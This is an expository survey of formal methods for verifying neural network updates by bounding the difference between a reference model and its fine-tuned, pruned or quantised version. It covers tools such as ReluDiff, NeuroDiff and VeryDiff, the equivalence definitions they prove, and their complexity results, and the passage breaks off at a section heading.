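# Differential and incremental verification of neural network updates

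## What does it mean to check a change instead of a whole model?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Engineers often train a deployed network further on new data, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or repair a fault found in service. Each of these changes the weights, so the resulting function is different from the one that was tested. Differential and incremental verification check the new network by examining how it differs from the old one and trying to reuse the earlier findings, instead of starting from scratch. The older network, which someone has already checked or has reason to trust, is the reference model. An update is any change to the weights, and the updated model is the result.

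### Networks and their updates

Most of the theory concerns feed-forward networks, in which numbers pass through a fixed sequence of layers and never loop back. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple non-linear function to each result. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For a list of inputs y, the layer outputs ReLU(Wy + b), where the matrix W holds the layer's weights and b its constants. The first neuron of the toy network in *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) computes max(0, 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂), and a full-sized network combines a great many such neurons.

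The ReLU's kink at zero makes these functions useful but also hard to reason about. Each neuron is either "on" (its sum is positive and passes through) or "off". Once the on-off pattern is fixed, the whole network is a linear function, but a network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns.

Updates come in several kinds. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new data, usually in small steps. Engineers often fine-tune large models with a LoRA adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product they add to a frozen weight matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and an adapter of rank 8, training adjusts about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, though the product can still change every entry of the full matrix. Pruning deletes connections by setting their weights to zero. Quantisation rounds the weights to a coarser grid. In the toy network of Paulsen and colleagues,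 the grid is the whole numbers, so 1.9 and −2.1 become 2 and −2. Retraining runs the training procedure again, often to recover accuracy lost through pruning.

In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) contrast network updates with changes to ordinary software. A programmer's revision typically changes a small part of a large program, and a checker can concentrate on that part. Most updates to a network change weights across one or many layers, so the checker has no small part to concentrate on.

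### Why an old inspection loses its force

Whatever people learn about a model by inspecting it applies to one exact set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) says that a released language model accumulates a benchmark report, a red-team review (in which testers attack the model on purpose), integration tests, and increasingly an external sign-off. It calls the consequence of changing the weights "loss of certification". In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) describe the same problem in automated driving, where a team keeps fine-tuning the network that interprets the camera image and so invalidates its own earlier safety proof. They ask formally whether the new network keeps its outputs within a safe set for every input under consideration, given that the old one does.

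Updating a language model puts its safety training at risk, because the update alters the same weights that hold that training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recounts earlier findings that fine-tuning can weaken a model's guardrails even when the new data contain nothing harmful. In its own experiments on 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two base models, the size of the effect varied with the base model, the dataset and the length of training. In *SafeAnchor* (2026), ordinary LoRA fine-tuning through a succession of specialist domains lowered the safety score of Llama-2-7B-Chat by 47.8 points, from about 91. This shows that such a collapse can happen, but the loss may not be typical, since the figure comes from one fairly old model in a paper that proposes a remedy.

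Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) write in *Provably Safe Model Updates* that, without advance guarantees, safety-critical uses would require inspecting the whole model again after each update. This is often impractical because it takes too much computation, the update cannot wait, or the original training data are unavailable. The problem gets worse the more often a model changes. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that continual learning, in which a deployed model keeps adjusting its weights, could undermine rules that treat a model as a fixed object, since a model that was safe at inspection could drift. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) treats preserving safety properties through updates as a primary concern for systems that contribute to their own training. *Thomson* (2026), which describes the continual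 training of a large model, makes the change from the starting checkpoint the main quantity that its evaluation has to measure.

### Testing on samples and proving over a region

Saying that a model "passed" requires a specification of what it had to do. In *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, Wei and Liu (2021) use specifications that consist of a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs. In their example, the inputs are images of an apple from different angles, and the acceptable outputs are all those that classify the image as "apple". The set of inputs is called the input region, and a model f meets the specification if f(x) is acceptable for every x in that region.

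Testing means running the model on some of those inputs and checking its answers. It takes little computation, works on models of any size, and often finds faults quickly. But as Paulsen and colleagues stress, it cannot prove that there are none, because slightly brightening or darkening the pixels of even one photograph can produce infinitely many images. The choice of sample also affects the result. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that conclusions about how fine-tuning affects safety can change with the benchmark and with the automated judge, partly because fine-tuned models sometimes give incoherent answers that such judges score unreliably.

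A proof covers the whole region at once. The program that searches for it, a verifier, usually works with ranges instead of single inputs. Wei and Liu illustrate this on a network with one hidden layer, inputs between −5 and 3, and a specification that the output must lie between −2 and 12. Pushing the input range through the layers by interval arithmetic gives an output range of 0 to 13. This range is guaranteed to contain every real output, but it is too wide to pass the check. Splitting the inputs at −1 and treating the halves separately gives output ranges of 2 to 10 for one half and 0 to 5 for the other. Both are within the specification, so it holds, and the earlier upper bound of 13 was an overestimate produced by the interval arithmetic.

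A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample, which is an input on which the model fails. The single pass over the whole interval in Wei and Liu's example was sound but incomplete. Any proof it reported would have been valid, but its failure to find one left open whether the property held. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, call this outcome a false alarm and describe checking for it by running the supposed counterexample through the real network. If the network does not fail on that input, the verifier splits the problem and tries again, which is how most complete verifiers work.

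In the worst case, a complete verifier has to check all 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Ugare and colleagues complain that complete verifiers also had to start over after even a slight change to the weights, which is one reason developers still rely mainly on test accuracy. Incomplete methods can handle larger networks. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) reported that they scaled to several hundred thousand parameters, which was impressive for a proof but is tiny compared with a language model. Soundness is a claim about the network as a mathematical function, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) cautions that it may not hold for the software that runs the network.

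### The margin argument

Checking only the change can be enough when the reference model meets its specification with room to spare. A specification can be written as a quantity s that must not fall below zero, such as a permitted maximum minus the model's output. Suppose that for the reference model, s is at least some positive margin m at every input in the region. If the update changes s by less than m at every input in the region, then s stays above m − m = 0, and the updated model also meets the specification. The updated model doesn't have to be verified directly, but the bound on the change must be established for the whole region, which a small difference on a test set does not do.

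For example, in the neuron from the toy network above, let x₁ range from 4 to 6 and x₂ from 1 to 5. The reference neuron, max(0, 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂), reaches at most 9.3, when x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 1. Quantisation turns it into max(0, 2x₁ − 2x₂). Before the ReLU, the two differ by 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, which is at most 1.1 in this region. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the update changes the output by at most 1.1.

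If the specification requires the output to stay below 11, the reference model has a margin of 1.7. Quantisation changes the output by at most 1.1, so the quantised neuron is also safe, and its true maximum is 10. If the limit is 9.8, the margin is 0.5, so the argument does not apply, and the quantised neuron breaks the specification. If the limit is 10.3, the margin is 1.0, slightly less than the possible change, so the argument is again inconclusive, even though the quantised neuron is safe with its maximum of 10. The largest change occurs at x₁ = 6, x₂ = 5, where the output is far below the limit. At the input where the margin is smallest, the output changes by only 0.7. The argument compares the largest change with the smallest margin even when they occur at different inputs. It can therefore fail to prove that a safe update is safe, but it will not pass an unsafe one as long as its premises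 hold.

A classifier's answer depends on the gaps between its scores. Suppose the reference model scores "apple" at least 3 points above every other class throughout the region. An update that shifts each score by less than 3 could still change the answer, since "apple" might lose 2 points while "pear" gains 2. Keeping every shift below 1.5 guarantees that "apple" stays on top, because each gap then shrinks by less than 3.

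Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, tried the argument on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance that is a standard benchmark in this field. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Xiang and Shao paired 27 of them with much smaller compressed versions, which had two layers of ten neurons, and computed an upper bound ε on the output difference within each pair. They then enlarged the set of unsafe outputs by ε and verified the small network against this stricter requirement. If the small network meets it, the original is safe too. The usual order is to start from a proof about the original network, but the bound ε works for inference in either direction.

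In 18 of the 27 cases, the safety of the small network was enough to prove the large one safe. The other nine remained uncertain, and full verification of the originals showed that six were safe and three were not. The method could not prove those six safe because ε was too large for the available margin. It was above 0.036 in each of them and below 0.026 in all 18 successes.

One original network took 94 seconds to verify in full and 0.2 seconds through its compressed version, but the overall saving was much smaller. Xiang and Shao conclude that the method significantly reduced the total time, yet their timings show a saving of about a fifth, not counting the time to compute ε, which they don't list separately. Full verification of all 27 networks took about 2,240 seconds, and roughly 1,790 of those went to the nine uncertain networks, which must still be verified in full. The transfer succeeded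 mostly on networks that were quick to verify anyway.

Wei and Liu apply the same idea, under the name "perturbation tolerance", to networks that adapt while in use. After a full computation, they derive how far the weights can move before the result stops applying. They skip the new computation as long as the weights stay within that distance. They measure the distance from the last fully analysed version, not the most recent one, so the check accounts for small updates that together exceed the limit even if none does alone.

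### The older model as a specification

So far, someone has had to write the specification. This is feasible for a rule such as that an aircraft must not turn towards an intruder, but not for most of what people want from a network. Nobody can define in pixel values which images show an apple, let alone write a formula for when an assistant has refused a dangerous request. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) observe in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that equivalence to an older network is "comparatively easy to formalize". The requirement can be that the two networks' outputs differ by less than some ε for every input in the region (ε-equivalence), or that both networks always choose the same class (Top-1 equivalence). Neither definition requires a description of an apple, because the older network's outputs are treated as correct, including any that are wrong. If an update is supposed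 to change behaviour, its developers can require equivalence only on the inputs where nothing should change.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a loosely similar idea. Developers need not publish certain safety summaries for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Teuber and colleagues show that deciding Top-1 equivalence for ReLU networks is coNP-complete, as others had shown for ε-equivalence. Both problems are therefore in the same complexity class as verifying a single network, and every known method for solving them can take exponential time in the worst case. For checking a change to be faster than verifying the whole model, it has to take advantage of how close the two networks are to each other.

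Researchers use that closeness in different ways. Differential verification bounds the output difference directly by following both networks through their layers in step. Incremental verification checks the original property on the updated model alone, but reuses the reference model's proof to save time. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify a whole region of weight settings, called a locally invariant domain, before any update exists, and then confine later updates to it. *SafeAdapt* (2026) extends this approach to systems trained by trial and error. Behavioural comparison runs both versions on the same inputs to look for answers that have changed or become worse, but it provides no proof. Model diffing compares the two networks' weights or internal activations to learn what the update did.

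## How can a proof bound the difference between two networks?

Running an ordinary verifier on each network separately and subtracting one output range from the other in practice gives bounds far too wide to prove that the networks are ε-equivalent, even when they are identical.

### Why separate analyses fail

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. The sum of two ranges runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. Multiplying a range by a constant multiplies both ends, and swaps them if the constant is negative. Subtraction has to allow for the most extreme combinations of values, so [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c].

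The extremes of two networks' output ranges may never occur on the same input. Paulsen and colleagues give the example of two functions, 2.1x and 2x, where x lies between −1 and 1. Their ranges are [−2.1, 2.1] and [−2, 2], and subtracting them gives [−4.1, 4.1]. The true difference is 0.1x, which never exceeds 0.1 in size. The subtracted range is too wide because it allows x to be 1 in one function and −1 in the other, although both always receive the same x.

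Symbolic intervals avoid this mistake for linear functions. The verifier subtracts the expressions 2.1x and 2x to get 0.1x, and only then substitutes the range of x. This doesn't work directly for a ReLU, because ReLU(2.1x) bends at zero and no single linear expression describes it over the whole range. ReluVal, a single-network verifier from 2018, therefore replaces ReLU(2.1x) with the numeric range [0, 2.1]. Treating ReLU(2x) the same way gives [0, 2], so the computed difference is [−2, 2.1], while the true range is [0, 0.1].

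The error grows as it passes through further layers. Paulsen and colleagues show this on their toy network, which has two hidden layers of two neurons each, and its quantised copy. For x₁ between 4 and 6 and x₂ between 1 and 5, subtracting the two output ranges bounds the difference only to [−25.76, 22.93]. They also merged the two networks into one larger network that outputs the difference, so that an existing verifier could take the shared inputs into account. This tightened the bound only to [−21.36, 19.13], because the verifier still had to approximate each ReLU separately. Their own method gave [−0.53, 6.81] on its first pass.

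Paulsen and colleagues then tried the easiest case, proving that a network equals itself. ReluVal ran on the merged network for several hours without finishing. DeepPoly, a verifier from 2019, could not have succeeded however long it ran, because it cannot refine an inconclusive result. Their tool, ReluDiff, proved in under a second that the difference was smaller than any chosen ε.

Splitting the input region into small enough pieces eventually makes the naive method work, but it takes too many pieces to be practical. Subtracting a network's output range from an identical range gives an interval that extends from zero by the range's full width in both directions. To get a bound below ε, the pieces must be so small that the network's output varies by less than ε within each one. Halving the range of each of five inputs ten times already produces 2⁵⁰ pieces, about a quadrillion.

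### Carrying the difference through a layer

ReluDiff pairs each neuron in the reference model with its counterpart in the updated model and moves through both networks in lock-step, keeping a bound on the difference at every pair. Suppose that the values u enter a layer in the reference model and the values v enter the same layer in the updated model. The difference so far is Δ = u − v. Before the ReLU, the reference layer computes W₁u + b₁ and the updated layer computes W₂v + b₂. Adding and subtracting W₁v turns the difference between these into

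new difference = W₁Δ + (W₁ − W₂)v + (b₁ − b₂).

This is exact algebra. The term W₁Δ carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and (W₁ − W₂)v adds the effect of the weight change in this layer. Δ is zero at the input because both networks receive the same input. If the networks are identical, the other terms are also zero, so the difference stays at zero however deep the networks are.

Under this rule, a small weight change adds little to the difference between the networks unless the layer's inputs are large, but the full weights of every later layer then multiply that contribution. Two networks can therefore be hard to compare because a small difference in the first layer, or any slack in its bound, can become large at the output.

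ReluDiff also computes the ordinary ranges of both networks, because the rule uses v and the ReLU step depends on which neurons are on. One pass therefore takes more work than analysing each network once, so ReluDiff can save work only by using fewer passes.

### What a ReLU does to a difference

Let s be the sum that enters a neuron in the reference model, t the sum that enters its counterpart, and d = s − t. Over the input region, each neuron is always on, always off, or unstable, which means that its sum can take either sign. The two neurons together give nine cases:

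| Reference neuron | Updated neuron | Difference after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 |
| on | on | d |
| on | off | s |
| off | on | −t |
| unstable | off | ReLU(s) |
| off | unstable | −ReLU(t) |
| on | unstable | the smaller of d and s |
| unstable | on | the larger of d and −t |
| unstable | unstable | between 0 and d |

When the update is small, a neuron's ReLU inputs in the two networks, s and t, are nearly equal, so most pairs of corresponding neurons are both on, both off or both unstable. If both are on or both are off, the verifier loses no precision. If both are unstable, it has to approximate, but the difference after the ReLU still lies between 0 and d, the difference between s and t, however large s and t are. A single-network verifier cannot use this bound because it never computes d.

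In the earlier example, both ReLU(2.1x) and ReLU(2x) are unstable for x between −1 and 1. Their inputs differ by 0.1x, so their outputs differ by an amount in [−0.1, 0.1]. This range is twice as wide as the true range of [0, 0.1] but about twenty times narrower than [−2, 2.1]. The algorithm that Paulsen and colleagues first printed gives a looser bound at one end, about 2. They state the tighter bound in a footnote and prove it in an appendix.

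Suppose a second layer multiplies the first layer's output by 1.1 in the reference model and by 1 in the updated model. The difference from the first layer contributes 1.1 × [−0.1, 0.1] = [−0.11, 0.11]. The weight change of 0.1 multiplies the updated model's values, which lie in [0, 2], and contributes [0, 0.2]. Adding the two gives [−0.11, 0.31], while the true range is [0, 0.31]. Bounding each model's output separately and subtracting the intervals would give [−2, 2.31].

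### Splitting the inputs

If the bound at the output is below ε, the proof is complete. If not, ReluDiff runs both networks on a few sample inputs to look for a real violation. When it finds none, it cuts the range of one input in half and analyses the halves separately. For ReLU(2.1x) and ReLU(2x), a cut at zero removes all the error, because both neurons are off in the left half, where the difference is 0, and on in the right half, where it is 0.1x.

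When a network has many inputs, most of the possible cuts do little to tighten the bound. ReluVal cuts the range of the input that it estimates has the most influence on the output. It estimates influence by multiplying the width of the input's range by the output's gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that input. ReluDiff instead uses the gradient of the difference between the two networks' outputs.

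Paulsen and colleagues illustrate this with a small network whose output depends mainly on x₁. ReluVal scores x₁ at 1.65 and x₂ at 0.5, so it splits the range of x₁. But the update mainly changed the weights attached to x₂. The two networks' gradients differ by only 0.1 with respect to x₁ but may differ by as much as 1 with respect to x₂, so ReluDiff splits the range of x₂.

The benefits of better bounds and better cuts multiply, because each further level of splitting can double the number of pieces. In one set of problems on the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, ReluDiff needed about 14 levels on average and ReluVal about 29. ReluDiff examined roughly 66,000 pieces and took less than a minute for 42 networks, while ReluVal examined more than 66 million and took over six hours.

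### What ReluDiff proved

The full ReluDiff experiment had 842 problems on 49 networks. Forty-five came from ACAS Xu, three recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, and one recognised human activities from a phone's motion sensors. Each update truncated the network's weights from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. ReluDiff had 30 minutes per problem to prove that the original and truncated networks' outputs for a chosen class differed by less than a fixed ε. For ACAS Xu, ε was 0.05, on scores that run from −0.5 to 0.5.

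ReluDiff proved 745 of the 842. ReluVal proved 413 and DeepPoly 322, both run on the merged networks. ReluDiff's advantage depended heavily on the input region. When only three pixels of a digit could vary, all three tools proved all 100 cases on the smallest MNIST network. When every pixel could vary by up to three grey levels out of 255, ReluDiff proved all 100 cases on a network with 1,024 hidden neurons, and the other tools proved none. On the largest network, with 4,096 hidden neurons, ReluDiff proved only 22 of the 100 cases, and the 78 it missed made up most of its 97 failures.

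These results are strong evidence for tracking the difference but weaker evidence that the method can verify real updates. Truncating to 16 bits is a very small update, typically changing a weight by less than a tenth of one per cent. No other differential verifier existed at the time, so the comparison was with tools built for single networks, and Paulsen and colleagues had to adapt the problems to suit them. Unlike many verifiers, ReluDiff rounds every bound outwards so that rounding errors in its own arithmetic cannot make a range too narrow.

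### From flat bounds to tilted ones

ReluDiff loses accuracy at unstable neurons because it replaces a symbolic expression with two fixed numbers. The analysis of later layers then has no record of how the difference depends on the input. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) is designed to preserve some of that dependence.

The difference after the ReLU is ReLU(n + Δ) − ReLU(n), where n is the sum entering a neuron in one network and n + Δ is the sum entering the matching neuron in the other. Plotted over all values of n and Δ, this difference is a surface made of four flat pieces. ReluDiff bounds the surface above and below with horizontal planes. NeuroDiff tilts both planes to fit the surface more closely. A tilted plane is still a linear expression, so the verifier can pass it to the next layer in symbolic form.

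NeuroDiff also represents some uncertain differences with new variables. For example, the verifier can call the difference between one pair of neurons x₃ and carry x₃ forward like another input. If a later layer adds 3x₃ through one path and subtracts x₃ through another, the result is 2x₃. Without this variable, the verifier would treat the two contributions as unrelated and add up their worst cases. Adding a variable for every unstable pair would be slow and can make the bounds worse, so NeuroDiff uses heuristics to choose which pairs get one.

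Paulsen and Wang measure the effect of each step on a toy network much like the earlier one, with both inputs between −2 and 2 and weights rounded to whole numbers. Analyzing the two networks separately bounds the output difference to [−21.83, 21.12], and ReluDiff narrows this to [−3.11, 2.56]. Using tilted planes narrows it to [−1.97, 1.42], and adding a named variable narrows it further to [−1.65, 1.18]. Most of the improvement comes from tracking the difference at all, but the two refinements still halve ReluDiff's range. On a benchmark of 49 networks, they report that NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster and up to five times more accurate than ReluDiff. Both figures are best cases and don't indicate typical gains.

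### Zonotopes

VeryDiff, Teuber and colleagues' tool, keeps the lock-step method but represents the ranges as zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points reachable from a centre by adding a fixed list of vectors, called generators, each scaled by a number between −1 and 1. In two dimensions, it is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example. Two inputs between 0 and 1 become x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂, where the sliders e₁ and e₂ each range from −1 to 1. One neuron adds the inputs, which gives 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂. Another subtracts them, which gives 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂. The maximum of each expression is its constant plus the absolute values of its coefficients, and the minimum is its constant minus those values. The first expression lies between 0 and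 2, and the second lies between −1 and 1.

Weighted sums of zonotopes are exact, and the sliders record which quantities move together. The ReLU needs an approximation only at an unstable neuron, which here is the second one. The verifier encloses that neuron's output in a sloping strip and adds a new slider, e₃, for the position within the strip. Athavale and colleagues use 0.5 + 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.5e₃, which covers every true value, although a strip half as wide would too. The network's output is the sum of the two neurons. The analysis gives it a range of 0 to 3, while the true range is 0 to 2.

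When two copies of this network are analysed separately, they share e₁ and e₂ because they receive the same input, but each gets its own e₃ because the analysis approximates the ReLU once per copy. Subtracting one copy's output from the other cancels everything except the two approximation errors. These could have opposite signs, so the bound on the difference is [−1, 1], even though the copies are identical and share their inputs.

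VeryDiff encloses the difference itself in a third zonotope, called a differential zonotope. It starts at zero and follows the same rule for weighted sums as before. At a ReLU, the update depends on which of the nine cases in the table applies. In six of them, VeryDiff can write the difference directly from the zonotopes it already has. In the other three, where one neuron is unstable and the other is either on or also unstable, it adds a new slider. For the two identical copies, the differential zonotope stays at exactly zero.

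VeryDiff improves on ReluDiff's fixed numbers in the example of ReLU(2.1x) and ReLU(2x). Here x is a slider, e₁, and the difference before the ReLU is 0.1e₁. VeryDiff's rule turns this into 0.05e₁ + 0.05e₂. The range is still [−0.1, 0.1], but for any particular x the uncertainty is half as wide. If the next layer subtracted 0.05x, the range would shrink to [−0.05, 0.05]. ReluDiff's range would grow to [−0.15, 0.15], because its fixed numbers don't record how the difference depends on x.

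To prove ε-equivalence, VeryDiff checks whether the differential zonotope lies entirely within ε of zero. If it does not, the tool cuts the input region in half and tries again. Teuber and colleagues do not claim that this procedure is complete. The two networks must have the same number of layers, but the layers can differ in width because the tool can pad the narrower one with zeros.

### VeryDiff on pruned networks

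Teuber and colleagues used VeryDiff to compare ACAS Xu and MNIST networks with pruned versions, some of which were trained further. These updates are more demanding than truncating the weights. They ran four competing tools on the same problems. Two are general-purpose verifiers, Marabou and α,β-CROWN, and α,β-CROWN is among the strongest available. The other two, NNEquiv and MILPEquiv, are designed to compare networks, but NNEquiv does not analyse the weight differences.

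NeuroDiff's software checks a slightly different property, so Teuber and colleagues used that property in a separate comparison with VeryDiff. The speedups below are medians over the problems that both tools solved.

| Benchmark | Tool | Equivalence proved | Counterexamples found | VeryDiff's median speedup |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ACAS Xu | VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | – |
| | α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 15.4 |
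| | Marabou | 110 | 109 | 141.3 |
| | NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 37.3 |
| | MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | 7,224.8 |
| MNIST | VeryDiff | 352 | 62 | – |
| | α,β-CROWN | 175 | 110 | 516.9 |
| | Marabou | 10 | 24 | 183.9 |
| | NNEquiv | 0 | 103 | 12.6 |
| ACAS Xu, NeuroDiff's property | VeryDiff | 169 | 161 | – |
| | NeuroDiff | 121 | 79 | 43.1 |
| MNIST, NeuroDiff's property | VeryDiff | 457 | 242 | – |
| | NeuroDiff | 410 | 48 | 4.5 |

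VeryDiff proved the most equivalences in every comparison. On MNIST it proved twice as many as α,β-CROWN, with a speedup of more than 500 times. Teuber and colleagues warn that this speedup may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN spent 80 per cent of its time there refining the ranges of individual neurons. They consider the counts of solved problems accurate.

VeryDiff is weaker at showing that two networks differ. On MNIST it found 62 counterexamples, against 110 for α,β-CROWN and 103 for NNEquiv. Teuber and colleagues suspect that α,β-CROWN found the most because of its adversarial attacks, which search directly for inputs that break a property. A missed counterexample leaves open a question that another tool could have settled, though it doesn't invalidate VeryDiff's proofs. It therefore makes sense to run an attack before attempting a proof.

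Tools can perform differently for reasons other than their central idea, such as the programming language or the way they split the inputs. The best evidence that tracking the difference matters is therefore a comparison of VeryDiff with and without its differential zonotope. With it, VeryDiff certified 1,430 per cent more MNIST problems for ε-equivalence than when it analysed the networks separately, or about 15 times as many. The benefit was greatest for larger input regions. However, proving that two classifiers choose the same class became slower.

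Habeeb and Prabhakar argued in 2024 that general-purpose verifiers could handle such comparisons well enough. Teuber and colleagues believe their own results refute this, at least for networks with similar weights. They expect the speedups to shrink as the weights move further apart and more ReLU approximations accumulate. Their experiments with pruned networks show that the method also works for changes other than rounding, but those networks have only a few hundred to a few thousand neurons.

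### Two inputs to one network

Two papers from the summer of 2026 extend the same mathematics to a related problem, comparing two inputs to one network, but neither verifies an update. Both aim to prove global robustness, which requires that similar inputs lead to similar outputs everywhere in a large region.

In this setting, both sides have the same weights, so the term (W₁ − W₂)v disappears from the rule. All the difference comes from the inputs, and it can no longer start at zero. Athavale and colleagues found that obvious ways to encode a small input difference were either unsound or too loose. For instance, letting both inputs share all their sliders forces them to be equal, which leaves out the unequal inputs that need checking.

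Their solution, the "differential halo zonotope", gives the two inputs one large shared slider and a small separate slider each. For inputs between 0 and 1 that may differ by up to 0.1, these are 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂ and 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃. The difference is 0.05e₂ − 0.05e₃, which is never more than 0.1. Their tool, TwoSafe, builds on VeryDiff and handles networks with up to 500 ReLU neurons, while the previous best method for this property reached 15. They also checked the core of their soundness proof in Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step.

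Many verifiers split on an unstable neuron, treating the cases where it is on and off separately. SABRE, a tool by Fukuda and colleagues, improves on this by splitting the difference between two corresponding neurons into positive and negative cases. Once the sign is known, the difference after the ReLU lies between zero and the difference before it. In their toy example, splitting on a single neuron bounds the output difference to [−0.15, 0.15], and splitting on the difference between neurons tightens this to [−0.067, 0.15].

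On 817 problems, SABRE solved more cases than methods that split on single neurons, and solved them faster. However, it is not complete, because knowing only the sign of each difference does not make the whole network linear. Splitting on every neuron's own sign eventually does, which removes all approximation. ReluDiff and VeryDiff also work with paired neurons, so the same kind of split could in principle help to compare a reference model with its update, but Fukuda and colleagues have not tested that.

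## What kinds of sameness can a difference bound prove?

A bound on the output difference is directly useful when the output is a quantity, such as a predicted speed. A classifier's users mostly want to know which class scores highest, and that can change even when the two networks' scores differ only slightly.

### Three definitions

Let f(x) be the reference model's outputs and g(x) the updated model's. ε-equivalence requires ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε for every x in the region, where ‖·‖ is a norm, such as the largest difference in any single output. Top-1 equivalence requires both models to score the same class highest for every x in the region. δ-Top-1 equivalence requires this only where the reference model's confidence is at least δ, a threshold of one half or more.

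Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, recommend ε-equivalence for predicting quantities and Top-1 equivalence for classification. Neither implies the other, although they call Top-1 equivalence the more relaxed of the two.

For example, suppose a classifier has one input x between 0 and 1, and scores "apple" at x and "pear" at 1 − x. It chooses "apple" when x is above 0.5. An update then lowers the apple score by 0.02 and raises the pear score by 0.02. No output moves by more than 0.02, so the networks are ε-equivalent for ε = 0.03. But the updated network chooses "apple" only when x is above 0.52, so the networks disagree whenever x is between 0.5 and 0.52. A smaller change would shrink this range but not eliminate it. Conversely, an update that doubles both scores never changes the chosen class, although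 it moves an output by as much as 1.

Teuber and colleagues also found cases in real networks where one of the two kinds of equivalence held and the other did not, when they cross-checked VeryDiff's results on pruned digit classifiers.

### The worst case

Deciding whether two ReLU networks ever differ by ε or more is a problem in the class NP, which means that a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" given the right hint. Here the hint is the on-off pattern of the neurons at an input where the networks differ by that much. Once the pattern is fixed, both networks are linear, and linear programming can find such an input in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of them, and nobody has found one. Proving equivalence means showing that the answer is "no". This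 puts it in the class coNP, which contains the problems in NP with their "yes" and "no" answers swapped.

The proofs that equivalence is coNP-complete turn an ordinary verification problem into a comparison of two networks. The original problem is to decide whether a single network N can produce an output that meets certain linear constraints. For ε-equivalence, Teuber and colleagues in 2021 compared N with a second network that contains N and an encoding of the constraints. They built the two networks so that their outputs can differ by at least ε exactly when N can meet the constraints.

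The VeryDiff paper's later proof for Top-1 equivalence uses two classes. One network outputs a + 1 and a − 1, where a is an output of N, so it always predicts class 1. The other outputs d and −d, where d is negative exactly when the input meets every constraint. The two networks therefore disagree on exactly the inputs that solve the original problem. Any fast method for checking equivalence could then verify single networks quickly too, so comparing two networks is no easier in the worst case than verifying one.

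Teuber and colleagues prove that δ-Top-1 equivalence is coNP-hard, but not that it is in coNP. The argument that places the other two problems in coNP uses a linear program, which can't express the exponentials in the confidence calculation.

These constructions pair networks that compute very different functions, whereas an update usually leaves most of the old function in place. A tool must be designed to benefit from that similarity. NNEquiv, the tool from the 2021 paper, follows the on-off patterns of one network and then the other without using the weight differences. When one network is a lightly rounded copy of the other, matching neurons switch at almost the same inputs, so NNEquiv has to cut the region twice in nearly the same place. This can double the work and leave pieces so thin that the arithmetic becomes unreliable. Its developers recommended ReluDiff for such pairs.

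### Why Top-1 equivalence gains nothing

If the reference model chooses class k, the gap between its score for k and its score for any rival class j is at least zero. Top-1 equivalence requires this gap to be at least zero in the updated model too. If the verifier has shown that the update lowers the gap by at most β, then knowing that the reference gap is at least zero guarantees only that the updated gap is at least −β. Unless β is zero, this doesn't rule out j scoring higher than k in the updated model. In the apple example, β is 0.04, and the argument fails for the inputs near 0.5.

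Teuber and colleagues conclude that this is a limit of differential verification itself, whichever shapes a tool uses to represent its ranges. In their experiments, VeryDiff proved Top-1 equivalence slightly less often when it tracked the difference. On digit classifiers that had been pruned and trained further, it succeeded in 1,401 cases with its differential zonotope and 1,433 without it. On classifiers that had only been pruned, the counts were 885 and 895. Tracking the difference took time that the tool could have spent splitting the region more finely.

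A difference bound can still prove Top-1 equivalence through the margin argument if the reference model's gap exceeds β everywhere in the region. But the verifier must first prove that the gap is this large, and in such regions it can often verify the updated model's choice directly with little more effort.

A more basic problem is that Top-1 equivalence is usually false over large regions. Almost any pruning slightly shifts the boundary between two classes, and the networks disagree on inputs between the old boundary and the new one. A better verifier cannot fix this, so the requirement has to change.

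### Confidence as a margin

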